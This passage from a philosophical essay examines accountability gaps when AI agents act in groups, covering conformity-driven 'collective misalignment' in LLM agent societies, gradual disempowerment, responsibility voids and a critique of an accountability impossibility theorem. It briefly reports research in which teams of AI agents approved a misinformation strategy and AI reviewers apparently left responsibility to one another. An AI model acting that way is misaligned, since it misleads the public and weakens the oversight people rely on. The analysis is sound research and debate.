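De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied groups of agents with no manager and no common task. In the main experiments, each group had fifty copies of one language model, each supporting one of two opposing positions. At each step, a program picked one agent at random, showed it what all the others supported, and asked it to choose one of the two positions. The agents gave no arguments and had no memory.

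De Marzo and colleagues tested nine models on a hundred pairs of positions. In almost all cases, one formula described the agents' choices well:

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

P is the probability that an agent picks the first position. The number m ranges from −1, if everyone in the group supports the second position, to 1, if everyone supports the first. The agent's own leaning is h, and β measures how strongly it follows the majority. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1.

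An agent with β = 2 and a slight leaning towards the first position, h = 0.1, picks that position about 60 per cent of the time in an evenly divided group. If 95 per cent of the group supports the second position, m is −0.9 and the probability falls to about 4 per cent. A group of such agents can then go on favouring the second position for a very long time because each agent follows the rest, even though every one of them leans towards the first. This can happen only if β is greater than 1 and the leaning is weak enough, which for β = 2 means h below about 0.27.

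More than 60 per cent of the pairs met these conditions for Google's model Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60 per cent for a Gemini model and 30 per cent for a ChatGPT model. One pair concerned whether to classify people by the gender they identify with or by biological sex. Groups of Gemma agents that started evenly divided settled on gender identity, but groups that started with 90 per cent favouring biological sex almost always kept that position. Between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the Gemma groups settled on renewable energy from any starting point. De Marzo and colleagues also found that temporary outside pressure could permanently change some groups' positions.

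They call a group misaligned if it holds the opposite of the position it would reach from an even start. A group can be misaligned in this sense without wronging anyone, for example by getting stuck on dogs when the choice is between cats and dogs, which was one of their pairs.

The experiment implies that an inspector who questioned each agent alone would find nothing unusual, and that the group's present state would not reveal how it got there. The inspector would need a history of the whole group, and if the agents had fifty different owners, it's quite possible that no owner would have kept one.

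### Does alignment compose?

Großmann cites both experiments to support his claim that alignment does not compose. He means that a group of aligned systems is not necessarily aligned, so people have to establish alignment again at each level, from the single model to the team to the society in which the team works. He concedes that the experiments use different notions of alignment and do not establish that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

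Given this concession, one could reply that perhaps the teams only exposed faults that the agents already had, since an agent fully committed to Claude's constitution would surely not have approved a strategy for spreading misinformation. The gap nearly disappeared with Opus 4.5 in two of the three settings, which gives this reply some support. Shen and colleagues say only that alignment does not compose "by default", and their results justify that weaker claim.

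A better argument for the stronger claim needs no experiment. It underlies Critch's economy of automated companies, and a simpler case from Parfit makes it clearer. Parfit describes fishermen on a large lake. Each will catch more over the next few seasons if he does not limit himself, but he will lower the total catch by much more than he gains. Nobody limits his catch, and after a few seasons the fishermen cannot feed their children. If each fisherman had an AI agent that ran his boat exactly as he wished, every agent would be perfectly aligned with its owner and the stock would still collapse. Closer alignment with the owners would not help, because the owners' wishes conflict.

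AI agents that are each aligned with their own owner's intentions are not necessarily aligned as a group. It is still an open question whether the group would be aligned if every agent perfectly met a shared standard, such as a constitution.

Engineers who study accidents have long known that a system can fail even when no component does. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI and argues that good test results for a model do not make the larger system safe. It also argues that people knew of the hazards before disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and did not act on them, for social, political and economic reasons, so these were not freak interactions that no one could have foreseen. If this is usual, many harms that seem to be no one's fault will turn out to involve someone who knew of the hazard. Slow harms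 may differ, though, since people rarely investigate them as thoroughly as an explosion.

### Structural risk, accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment

Several writers think that combinations of this kind could threaten whole societies. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that analysts usually explained harm from AI as either deliberate misuse or accidental failure. Some dangers fit neither description, such as the possibility that AI could destabilise nuclear deterrence. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a structural perspective, which examines people's circumstances as well as the people themselves. An analyst using it might ask whether a technology makes competition look more like a winner-takes-all contest. The idea has since become mainstream. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats systemic risks, including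 effects on jobs and human autonomy, as a third category beside malicious use and malfunctions.

In a comment on the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah pointed out that calling a problem "structural" can suggest that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. But an explanation can include both structure and fault. According to Kroll and colleagues, business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem in that aircraft. An investigator could describe that pressure and still hold Boeing responsible for giving in to it.

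The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), contrasts decisive catastrophes, which happen in a single overwhelming event, with accumulative ones, in which smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. People usually call these smaller harms ethical or social risks of AI. Unlike in the torturers' case, many of the contributions are already recognisable harms. The people behind a disinformation campaign, for example, could have to answer for it at once, without proof that it would one day contribute to a catastrophe. The accountability gap concerns the catastrophe as a whole. If courts and regulators dealt with each smaller harm as it arose, there might be much less left to accumulate.

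In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over the main systems of society if current trends and incentives continue, even without a hostile AI or a single transformative advance. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) works through an economic version of this scenario, in which AI displaces people from paid work until they cannot afford basic needs. It classifies the risk as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event.

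Most people today accept an employer replacing one clerk with software. Kulveit and colleagues call for more research, international coordination, comprehensive regulation and major changes to society, which are tasks for governments and international bodies more than for any one employer. Their account therefore indicates who should act now, but it gives displaced workers no one in particular to question. If the process went far enough, it would also weaken forums such as parliaments, which could not compel anyone to explain anything once they had lost their influence.

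According to the critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues both assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted. That assumption affects how likely their scenarios are, but not who would have to answer for them if they came true.

### Young's shared responsibility

In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed a kind of responsibility that does not require a culprit. Her main example was the clothing trade. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an importer, which passed its specifications to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, who organised work in many small factories and in people's homes. Workers in such chains often earn far less than the legal minimum wage. Factory owners who abuse them are to blame in the ordinary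 way. But many firms in the chain have narrow margins and face pressure from the firms they supply, and shoppers only buy the clothes.

Young calls this structural injustice. It exists when people and institutions, pursuing their own aims within accepted rules, together put large groups under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation while others benefit. A liability model assigns responsibility to whoever was at fault, but in Young's social connection model, everyone who contributes to the process is responsible for working to change it, even though they neither directed it nor intended its results. People with more power to change it have to do more. Even the workers share this responsibility, and they have the strongest motive to act.

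This would cover all forty vendors, the schools, the regulator and the former pupils. It is less clear that the pupils suffered a structural injustice in Young's sense, because others may not have gained at their expense. The pupils would have a stronger case if wealthy schools had kept human teachers and children from those schools now took most of the university places.

Young's model identifies people who should help change how schools use learning programs, but it does not require any of them to explain what happened in 2027, which is what the former pupils asked for. *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) describes this responsibility as political rather than moral or legal.

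The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected to this in her foreword to *Responsibility for Justice*, the book Young left unfinished when she died in 2006. Suppose someone has a responsibility to help change an unjust structure and does nothing. A year later, if responsibility looks only forward, she has the same task and has done nothing that counts against her. She could go on like this for the rest of her life. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* makes a related objection that the model plays down the culpability of American voters, as a political collective, for continuing the Iraq war by re-electing George W. Bush.

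Nussbaum's objection succeeds against anyone who knew about the injustice and ignored it, but not against people who had no way of knowing. Until 2042 the vendors had done nothing that deserved blame. If one of them reads the research and has still changed nothing by 2050, the former pupils can fairly ask it to account for those eight years. Young could accept this, because she meant her model to supplement the liability model. When someone fails to meet a forward-looking responsibility, people can later judge that failure in the ordinary way.

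Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, applies Young's model to AI and combines it with the work of the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel. Her version is closer to what the former pupils want, because she thinks responsibility includes a duty to give reasons to everyone affected by one's actions. Most of her examples come from the AI industry. The people who label training data in East Africa and South-East Asia often work very long hours for poor pay on short contracts, in conditions much like those Young described. Buddeberg doubts that campaigns against such powerful companies will succeed soon, but she holds that the duty to oppose injustice does not depend mainly on the chance of success.

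She takes from Apel the idea that people are jointly responsible for discovering problems, discussing them and making sure somebody is assigned to solve them. She gives the European Union's AI Office as an example of an institution that can take on such tasks. On Apel's view, everyone involved with the reading tutor in 2027 shared responsibility for assigning somebody to check on the pupils later.

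But each person can easily leave such a responsibility to the others. Shen and colleagues suspected that their AI reviewers did this, and compared it with what social psychologists call diffusion of responsibility in people. Buddeberg also says that shared responsibility has no fixed authority that people must answer to, since any member of the community may ask for reasons. A former pupil could therefore put her question to forty vendors and 400 schools, and each would owe her an answer only about its own part, unless someone had given it the task of answering about the whole.

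## Formal arguments that responsibility cannot always be shared out

Each of the forty vendors at least has part of the harm to explain. Some philosophers and computer scientists have tried to show the stronger claim that a group can bring about an outcome for which none of its members is responsible. Their standard example is a committee of three, with no AI involved.

### A committee that approves what every member opposes

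The philosopher Philip Pettit imagined a firm whose workers must decide whether to give up some pay to buy a safety device. A committee votes on three questions, and the pay cut goes ahead if each question gets a majority of yes votes. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) gives the members' views as follows.

| Question | A | B | C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the danger serious? | Yes | Yes | No | Carried |
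| Does the device work? | Yes | No | Yes | Carried |
| Can the workers bear the loss of pay? | No | Yes | Yes | Carried |
| Is the pay cut justified? (no vote on this) | No | No | No | The rules impose the cut |

All three members oppose the pay cut, each for a different reason, but it passes because each separate question gets a majority of two to one in its favor. The spouses of the worse-off workers complain. Pettit thinks they cannot blame any individual member, because each can truthfully say they opposed the cut.

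Braham and van Hees test this reply against three conditions for moral responsibility. A person must have chosen autonomously, the choice must have been a cause of the outcome, and the person must have had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. Nobody disputes that the members chose autonomously. Each of the six yes votes was also a cause, because the pay cut would have failed without it. If A had said no to the question about danger, for example, only B would have said yes to it.

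The remaining condition for responsibility is the opportunity to do otherwise. A could have blocked the cut by voting no throughout, but only by denying a danger that A believed to be serious. If voting insincerely is unacceptable, no member had an acceptable way to avoid contributing to the outcome, and none is responsible for it. If it is acceptable, all three are responsible. Braham and van Hees therefore think Pettit's case is incomplete until someone settles whether the members may vote insincerely. People may be reluctant to ask this of experts reporting on facts, but more willing to ask it of members voting on their interests.

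A responsibility void is an outcome for which nobody involved is responsible. In 2011 Braham and van Hees distinguished normative, epistemic and causal voids. Da Silva's *Responsibility Gaps* (2024) matches these to the usual conditions for responsibility. A committee's decision is a normative void if a moral rule against insincere voting removes each member's only way to avoid contributing to the outcome.

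An epistemic void comes from justified but false beliefs. Suppose a normally reliable colleague has told each member that the other two will vote no throughout. Each member then fills in the ballot honestly, mistakenly sure that it will make no difference.

In a causal void, nobody's conduct counts as a cause. Braham and van Hees use a test from legal theory under which a vote is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough for the outcome. If all three members had said yes to everything, the cut would have passed without any one member's support, but A's vote would still have been a cause, because A's and B's votes together would have been enough and B's alone would not have been. By this test, at least one member's vote is a cause however the committee votes, so a causal void would need a more unusual setting than this one.

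In 2011 Braham and van Hees concluded that the conditions for responsibility voids were too restrictive for such voids to matter much. They later found this less convincing outside committees. Their *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018) describes two friends who agree to meet but forget to say where. One goes to a station and the other to a café. Each is responsible for where she went, but neither is responsible for their failure to meet, since going to the other place would have given her no better chance of finding her friend. A missed meeting is only a nuisance, but similar failures of coordination may help to keep some farmers poor.

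Even in committees, allowing insincere votes does not always remove the responsibility void. Duijf and Van De Putte (2021), in *The problem of no hands*, agree that it removes the void in Pettit's case but prove that other voting procedures can still produce one. Suppose the firm can afford only one of three safety devices. Three committee members vote yes or no on each, and the firm buys a device only if exactly one wins a majority. A votes only for a guard rail, B only for an alarm and C only for an emergency switch. No device wins, the firm buys nothing, and a worker loses a hand. If each member treats the others' votes as coin tosses, voting for exactly one device gives about a 52 per cent chance of a purchase. Every other way of voting gives less, so each member did the best they could to avoid the outcome.

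Duijf and Van De Putte also prove that voids cannot arise in procedures of this kind if an extra yes can only push the decision in one direction. Here an extra yes can push it in either direction, because two winning devices are as bad as none.

Another way to prevent voids is to let one person decide. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) prove that if everyone has perfect information and the decision is yes or no, only an "elected dictatorship" never leaves a void. This is a procedure that always reaches a point where one person can settle the matter either way. An education ministry could come close to this by requiring a named official to approve or reject each tutor. Naumov and Tao also show that if there is a third option, such as "maybe", a procedure can avoid voids without giving anyone this power.

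In a related result, Braham and van Hees prove that only a procedure with a dictator can guarantee that neither voids nor fragmentation will occur. Responsibility is fragmented when people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. In their example, a hiring committee chooses Ben over Alice and Charlie. Ben and Alice both study social choice theory, so a member who voted for Alice may share responsibility for hiring a social choice theorist but not for hiring a man. Given the result, Braham and van Hees would rather accept some fragmentation.

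A responsibility void need not be an accountability gap. The workers' families can still question the three members, who know why they voted as they did and can presumably meet again and reverse the cut. Whether or not any of them deserves blame, the members can meet the five conditions for being in a position to answer, at least as a group.

### The Accountability Incompleteness Theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, set out to prove that in some groups of people and AI agents, responsibility cannot be fully shared out among the members. These groups contain a loop. In their hospital example, a diagnostic model informs a treatment recommender, which advises a physician, whose findings go back to the diagnostic model.

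In one formal argument, each agent i, which may be a person or an AI system, has a share ρᵢ of the responsibility for an outcome, between 0 and 1. A legitimate division of responsibility must satisfy four axioms.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | Only an agent whose action affected the chance of the outcome may have a share | If ρᵢ > 0, then CEᵢ > 0, where CEᵢ is the agent's causal effect |
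| Foreseeability bound | An agent's share may not exceed the probability of the outcome given its action and what it knew | ρᵢ ≤ κᵢ, where κᵢ is that probability |
| Non-vacuity | At least one agent has a share of some minimum size | ρᵢ ≥ τ for some i, where τ > 0 |
| Completeness | The shares add up to the whole | Σρᵢ = 1 |

Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an AI agent's autonomy in four ways, but their result uses only two. Executive autonomy is the probability that the agent does something its supervisor would not approve. Epistemic autonomy is the degree to which its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Both range from 0 to 1, and *a* is the lowest product of the two among the AI agents in the loop.

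The crucial step is a lemma about outcomes that only the members of the loop can affect. It holds that no member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − a. By the foreseeability bound, no member's share can then exceed 1 − a either, so the shares of n members add up to at most n(1 − a). Attributability rules out giving the remainder to anyone outside the loop. But completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible when n(1 − a) is less than 1, or in other words when

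a > 1 − 1/n.

The threshold for a loop of three is about 0.67. If a is 0.8, each member may bear at most 0.2 of the responsibility. The three shares then add up to at most 0.6, so at least 0.4 belongs to nobody. This contradiction does not depend on the non-vacuity axiom.

If the theorem is sound, it matters for the argument about aligned systems, because one of the two unused measures is how far an agent's goals differ from its supervisor's. AI agents' goals could match their supervisors' exactly, and 0.4 of the responsibility would still belong to nobody.

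However, an agent can share its supervisor's goals and still usually act in ways the supervisor would not approve. A chess program designed to help its owner win, for example, might keep choosing moves the owner would never consider. For a to be 0.8, every AI agent in the loop must have an executive autonomy of at least 0.8, which means its supervisor would not approve at least four in five of its actions. But the reading tutor gave the kind of hints its vendor had designed and its teachers welcomed, so its executive autonomy, defined this way, was close to zero.

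The threshold is hard to reach even in Tibebu and Shemtaga's own examples. In the hospital loop, a is 0.175. In a trading firm whose eight AI agents act with much more freedom, it is 0.621, still below the threshold of 0.67. They have to raise the agents' autonomy until a reaches 0.7 before a tenth of the responsibility goes unassigned. In their third example, AI systems draft documents for elected officials and get no feedback from them in the same round of decisions. There is no loop, so the theorem does not apply, however autonomous the systems are.

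The proof also uses the number for executive autonomy to measure how much weight the agent's own policy has in its choices, compared with a human-aligned policy. An agent could always follow its own policy and still choose mostly actions that its supervisor would approve. Even a well-behaved tutor might therefore count as highly autonomous under this second meaning, which raises the question of whether the proof works.

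### Common outcomes and rare ones

Imagine a hospital loop where a is 0.8 and, on nine days out of ten, the loop's decisions leave at least one patient waiting more than four hours. According to the lemma, the physician cannot foresee this outcome with a probability above 0.2. But after working there for a year, she expects it with a probability of 0.9. She knows that most days are bad, even though she may be unable to tell which ones because she does not know what the AI agents believe.

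The appendix to Tibebu and Shemtaga contains an inequality that allows for this:

κ ≤ P(o) + √(I/2)

P(o) is the probability of the outcome before anyone considers what a particular agent knows, and I measures how much that agent's information reveals about the outcome. If P(o) is 0.9, the inequality permits a κ of at least 0.9. The next line of the proof states the limit that depends on autonomy but omits P(o) without explanation. A longer proof for loops starts from the premise that an autonomous agent's actions are hard to predict. But many different actions can lead to the same outcome, so someone who cannot predict the actions may still be able to predict the outcome.

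The lemma is therefore false for common outcomes. If all three members of the loop each give the long wait a probability of 0.9, the foreseeability bound allows their shares to total up to 2.7, so the shares can add up to 1.

Rare outcomes cause the opposite problem. Tibebu and Shemtaga also hold that responsibility can always be legitimately divided below the threshold. The original hospital loop is below it, with a at only 0.175, but suppose a drug reaction there affects one patient in a thousand. If each member foresees it with a probability of 0.001, they can bear at most 0.003 of the responsibility between them. Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof assumes that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1. They justify this with the same legal test of causation that Braham and van Hees use, but that test identifies which acts were causes and doesn't make the outcome any more likely beforehand.

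A doctor who prescribed the drug alone, without any AI, could bear at most 0.001 of the responsibility. The theorem establishes only that if n people each thought an outcome less likely than 1/n, no division of responsibility for it can satisfy both the foreseeability bound and completeness. Autonomous AI agents can contribute to this problem by making outcomes harder to foresee, but it can arise without a loop or an AI agent.

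### Should foresight limit responsibility?

Someone who accepts that simpler point might conclude that surprising harms leave responsibility unassigned. That conclusion depends on the two axioms being reasonable.

A man fires a rifle across a busy beach for fun, knowing he has a 1 per cent chance of hitting someone, and hits a swimmer. The foreseeability bound limits his share of the responsibility to 1 per cent. Nobody else was involved, so no one bears the other 99 per cent. Most people would hold him fully responsible, because he had no good reason to impose even a small risk of death on strangers.

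Foresight matters to blame. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who causes an explosion by flipping a switch may not be blameworthy if they had no reason to expect it. The example supports making foresight, or at least reason to expect the outcome, a condition of blame, but it does not show that blame must shrink in proportion to the risk once someone meets that condition.

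The bound would also be lenient toward careless people. Tibebu and Shemtaga calculate an agent's foresight from what it has observed and its internal state when it acts, so a person who never bothers to look into a risk may bear less responsibility for it than a careful colleague who does. Yet blaming people for negligence is an entrenched practice, as Greenberg points out in *What Does It Say About Me*. Greenberg quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart on an exchange over a broken vase, in which one person says "I just didn't think" and the other replies that they should have.

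Tibebu and Shemtaga support the bound partly with the principle that "ought implies can", but the man on the beach could easily have kept his rifle in its case. They also cite the idea in tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, that liability should be proportional to the probability that the defendant caused the harm. Courts consider that probability after the harm, when they do not know whose act caused it, as in the DES cases. It is different from how likely each manufacturer had thought the cancer was beforehand.

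Completeness is doubtful too, because it treats responsibility as a fixed amount to divide. If a third person joins two others in beating a man up, the first two's blame does not fall from a half each to a third each. Braham and van Hees note that some philosophers reject relative shares of a fixed sum, and their own theory determines only whether a person bears some responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that the law rejects partial allocation, since under joint liability each defendant is liable for the whole of an indivisible harm. But if three defendants are each liable for the whole, their shares add up to 3 rather than 1.

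### Longer loops and better records

The theorem's formula also implies that longer loops make responsibility easier to assign. The threshold rises from 0.67 with three members to 0.9 with ten. If a stays at 0.8, ten members may bear up to 2 in total, which is more than enough. A hospital with a loop of three could apparently solve its problem by adding seven clerks to the loop, provided each had some effect on the result.

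This happens because each new member brings another allowance of 0.2, and nothing in the formula makes the outcome harder to foresee as the loop grows. One would expect it to become harder, since each member then has more people and systems to predict. Thompson's problem of many hands supports this expectation. Tibebu and Shemtaga write at one point that a smaller loop means fewer systems exceed the threshold, which contradicts their formula, although their advice to avoid small loops is consistent with the formula.

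Tibebu and Shemtaga also conclude that no amount of transparency, oversight or auditing can remove the impossibility while autonomy stays the same. This is less discouraging than it sounds, because they count some of the effects of transparency as a reduction in autonomy. Suppose the AI agents in a loop of three have an executive autonomy of 0.9 and an epistemic autonomy of 0.89, which makes a about 0.8. If better explanations help their supervisor follow what the agents believe, and epistemic autonomy falls to 0.7 as a result, then a falls to 0.63. That is below the threshold, so transparency has removed the impossibility.

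### What the simulations and the model leave out

Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their result on 3,000 synthetic groups, each with five humans, five AI agents, and random autonomy scores and links. Some responsibility went unassigned in every group that had a suitable loop and a value of a above the threshold, and in no group below it. This outcome was guaranteed, because they calculated the unassigned share as 1 − n(1 − a), which is positive exactly when a is above the threshold of 1 − 1/n.

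The simulations can catch a programming mistake but cannot test the lemma, because no simulated agent had to predict anything. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that they checked only the model's internal consistency, and recommend estimating autonomy in real deployments next. Another useful study would ask people who work with AI agents to forecast particular outcomes, and check whether they can justify assigning probabilities above 1 − a.

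Even a corrected version would be of little use for analyzing delay. In the model, a group's members and the links between them stay fixed throughout the period studied. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest recalculating the threshold as the links change, but the shares would still depend on what each agent did and knew when it acted. If the tutor's vendor had a share of 0.5 in 2027, its share would still be 0.5 in 2042, eight years after its liquidation.

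## The case that someone is always answerable

Even if the vendor is partly responsible, the former pupils can do little with that fact in 2042. Some philosophers think we shouldn't be dividing up blame anyway. They concede that perhaps nobody deserves blame when an AI system causes harm, but hold that somebody still owes the victims an answer. If they are right, the weak point in the argument is step 3, which requires a party to meet all five conditions before it is in a position to answer.

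In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman distinguishes people who doubt that responsibility gaps exist from those who accept that they exist but see little cause for concern. The doubters' view bears most directly on step 3.

### Answering without being at fault

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2025), defends what he calls strict moral answerability. On his account, a person is answerable if others can intelligibly ask her to justify her conduct. An eyewitness can report what happened, but nobody asks her to justify it. Kiener proposes that causing a harm is enough to make a person answerable for it if she already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, whether or not she was at fault.

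Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck, without any negligence. Williams used the case to describe agent-regret, the sorrow of having caused something terrible. Kiener thinks the driver meets both clauses of the condition, because he caused the death and everyone who drives has an obligation to guard against hitting people. The child's parents can therefore demand an explanation, and the driver owes them one. He might say only that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control. Kiener thinks they are entitled to hear this from him even if they already know it.

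This differs from strict liability, under which evidence of care makes no difference. The lorry driver can escape blame by showing that he was careful, but he still has to answer the parents.

Shoemaker disagrees about the driver. On his account, people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and the child's death does not reflect the driver's judgment. The driver endorses no reason for hitting a child, and since he did nothing wrong, he has no grounds for driving differently in future.

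Kiener's argument against this view builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason persists when someone fails to act on it. If a father has good reason to take his children to the beach today and doesn't, he now has reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. Unlike the father, the lorry driver did everything his obligation required. But his precautions were meant to prevent anyone from being hurt, and somebody was hurt, so he too has reason to do the next best thing. Kiener argues that he must not call the death bad luck and say it had nothing to do with him, because that would be callous and would wrong the parents further by showing them disrespect. Answering their questions is a central part of avoiding that. Kiener presents this as the best explanation of what the driver owes, not as a conclusive argument.

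Shoemaker could accept everything said about the callous driver and still resist the conclusion. Perhaps the accident gave the driver a duty to be considerate to two grieving people without making him responsible for the death. I would be callous to shrug off a death I had merely witnessed, but no one would think me responsible for it.

But the parents can ask the driver to justify how the lorry was travelling, which they could not ask of a witness. Shoemaker's reply may therefore show that "responsible" is the wrong word without refuting Kiener's practical claim, which is the one that matters to the former pupils.

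### Too many people to ask

Kiener next replaces the driver with an AI system. Carol writes software that makes a car speed up when the sensors report a clear road, but it occasionally mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up and skids into a crash that neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone.

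Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are both answerable for the whole crash. Like the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, he would reject Tibebu and Shemtaga's completeness axiom. The obligation to answer may be less pressing for someone who contributed little, and it may be fitting to approach the larger contributors first, but even the smallest contributor owes a reply. Someone whose contribution never took effect is exempt. For example, if Dan's settings make the car accelerate, and a fault in Carol's backup system would have made it accelerate if his settings hadn't, only Dan has to answer.

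Testers, compliance officers, interface designers and executives also contribute to such a car, and all have obligations to guard against crashes. Kiener concludes that AI brings an abundance of responsible people instead of a gap. This creates a dilemma, because there are too many to question, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that someone could volunteer to answer. People often object that nobody can create responsibility just by declaring it, but on Kiener's view the volunteer was already answerable, and her stepping forward lets others question her without treating her unfairly.

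The dilemma is less severe for questioning people than for punishing them. Fining one of fifty equally involved engineers would be unjust, but an inquiry has good reason to call the three who know the most about the software.

### The tutor under both clauses

In the tutor case, the causation clause covers the designer, the vendor, the schools and the regulator, because all of them contributed. In the version with forty vendors, a contribution of half a percentage point is enough. A vendor could not excuse itself by arguing that a rival would have sold the schools an almost identical tutor, since the rival's product never had any effect. The contributors can answer to the pupils as a group even though no individual pupil can show that the tutor caused her own difficulties.

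The obligation clause is harder to apply. The lorry driver could not foresee this accident, but everybody knows that lorries hit people, whereas in 2027 nobody knew that early hints could weaken study habits. Kiener describes the general obligation as guarding against the risks normally associated with an activity, and he insists that it concerns particular types of harm. Whether the clause applies therefore depends largely on how broadly one describes the type of harm.

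Nobody had an obligation to guard against the harm if it is described as "losing the ability to study unaided because of early hints". Describing it simply as "harm" would mean that everyone had an obligation to guard against it, but Kiener rules out an obligation that broad. "Leaving a child a worse learner" seems a fair description for the schools, because preventing that is part of their job whatever teaching methods they use. It also seems fair for the vendor, which sold a product for teaching children. It is much less convincing for a company that supplied the underlying language model to thousands of businesses.

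A description of a harm can be tested by asking what precautions it would have called for. A school worried that the tutor would leave children worse learners could have occasionally set them unaided work. The effect was undetectable in 2027, so the results would have reassured the school. Like the lorry driver, it would have taken care and caused the harm anyway. If the tutor's synthetic voice had instead caused an illness unknown to medicine, only a very broad description would cover that harm, and no one could have named a precaution against it. Kiener's condition would then probably not apply. He offers it as sufficient but not necessary, so it would remain open whether anyone had to answer.

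Even where both clauses apply, the people they identify as owing an answer may no longer be able to give one. Hundreds of people may have owed the pupils an answer in 2027, but by 2042 the company no longer exists and some of those people have died. Having fewer people to question eases one side of Kiener's dilemma, but who is left depends on chance, and the lead designer faces the committee partly because she has outlived her colleagues.

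Step 3 as it stands is still open to an objection. An answer in Kiener's sense can consist of an acknowledgement, an assurance that the person took care, and perhaps an apology. None of these requires an archive or the authority to pay compensation. The designer, the schools and the regulator can all give such an answer in 2042. If "answer" means no more than this, step 3 is false and the tutor case contains no gap.

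But the child's parents learn nearly everything from the driver's "I did my best" because they know what driving involves, while the former pupils learn almost nothing when the designer says it. The pupils want to know why the tutor gave hints so early and why nobody tested them without it, and they want help with studying. Step 3 is still plausible if it concerns a full answer, which includes the reasons for the main decisions and some attempt at repair. The conclusion must then also be narrowed to the claim that no one can give a full answer.

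### The person in charge

Other philosophers deny the gap by pointing to whoever gave the order. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous drone that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its commander had told it to patrol the area and attack legitimate targets. Those who see a responsibility gap here say that she had no control over the bombing. Himmelreich replies that she controlled the risk of it. On his definition, a person controls an outcome if there is an order she can give such that:

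- if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations;
- if she did not give it, the outcome would occur in none of them.

The commander's order meets this test for a more general outcome, that soldiers in the area face a risk of wrongful attack by this drone. It does not meet the test for the bombing itself, because the drone might have identified the soldiers correctly.

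By the same test, a head teacher who adopted the reading tutor controlled whether her pupils faced a risk from it. But Himmelreich deals only with control and sets aside what a responsible person has to know. A commander knows that drones misidentify people, but the head teacher's excuse is that she did not know about the risk. A better account of control doesn't affect that excuse.

Himmelreich also defines a responsibility gap as a case where no one is responsible for something a machine did, although a human who had done the same thing would be. If thousands of human tutors had given the same early hints in the same ignorance, nobody would blame them either. So if responsibility means blame, the software case is not a responsibility gap on his definition. But the former pupils could still ask human tutors why they had been so quick to help. They don't have that option with the software,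 so the case can involve an accountability gap without a responsibility gap.

Calderonio argues that people control an AI system by starting it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow compared programmers with parents, whom nobody holds responsible for grown children who have left their care. Calderonio objects that an AI system never leaves human care, because a person must always activate it. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon chooses to do so knowing that it may make mistakes, so people can blame her for the result. Calderonio accepts that this argument may only narrow the responsibility gap.

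In the tutor case, a seven-year-old usually started each lesson. Calderonio looks for the last "relevant" will behind a harm, which presumably lets him pass over the child in favour of a teacher or head. But he would then need another reason for choosing between the teacher and the head, such as who had authority over the lessons. General knowledge that machines make mistakes is also a weak basis for holding someone responsible here, because the tutor made none. In *Are We Heading Towards a Post-Responsibility Era*, Kiener notes that responsibility may require more specific foresight than knowing that autonomous cars sometimes hit people.

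Records can strengthen the case against a person in charge. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that human decisions in war have always been opaque, and that an AI system can log the information it considered and the options it rejected. Such logs would help hold a commander to account soon after an attack. They would help less in the tutor's case, because the vendor may delete the earliest logs in 2028.

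A named human may also be unable to do the checking that accountability requires. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that language models trained on human preferences cannot be governed by norms, so the people who check their output have to carry all the accountability. That claim about language models is contentious, but Sarma's account of the checkers does not depend on it. In that account, organisations give them more output and less time, until they check only whether it looks right. So even if someone has to be accountable, it doesn't follow that anyone can be. If a teacher had three minutes a week to approve lessons for thirty pupils, the school could name her as the responsible human, but she would have no real chance to judge the lessons.

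### Parents, dogs and software engineers

Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, accepts that nobody may be to blame but argues that computing professionals must still take responsibility. If a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner, we expect the parents to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger might, we would think they did not understand something about being parents. We have similar expectations of someone whose dog bites a pedestrian.

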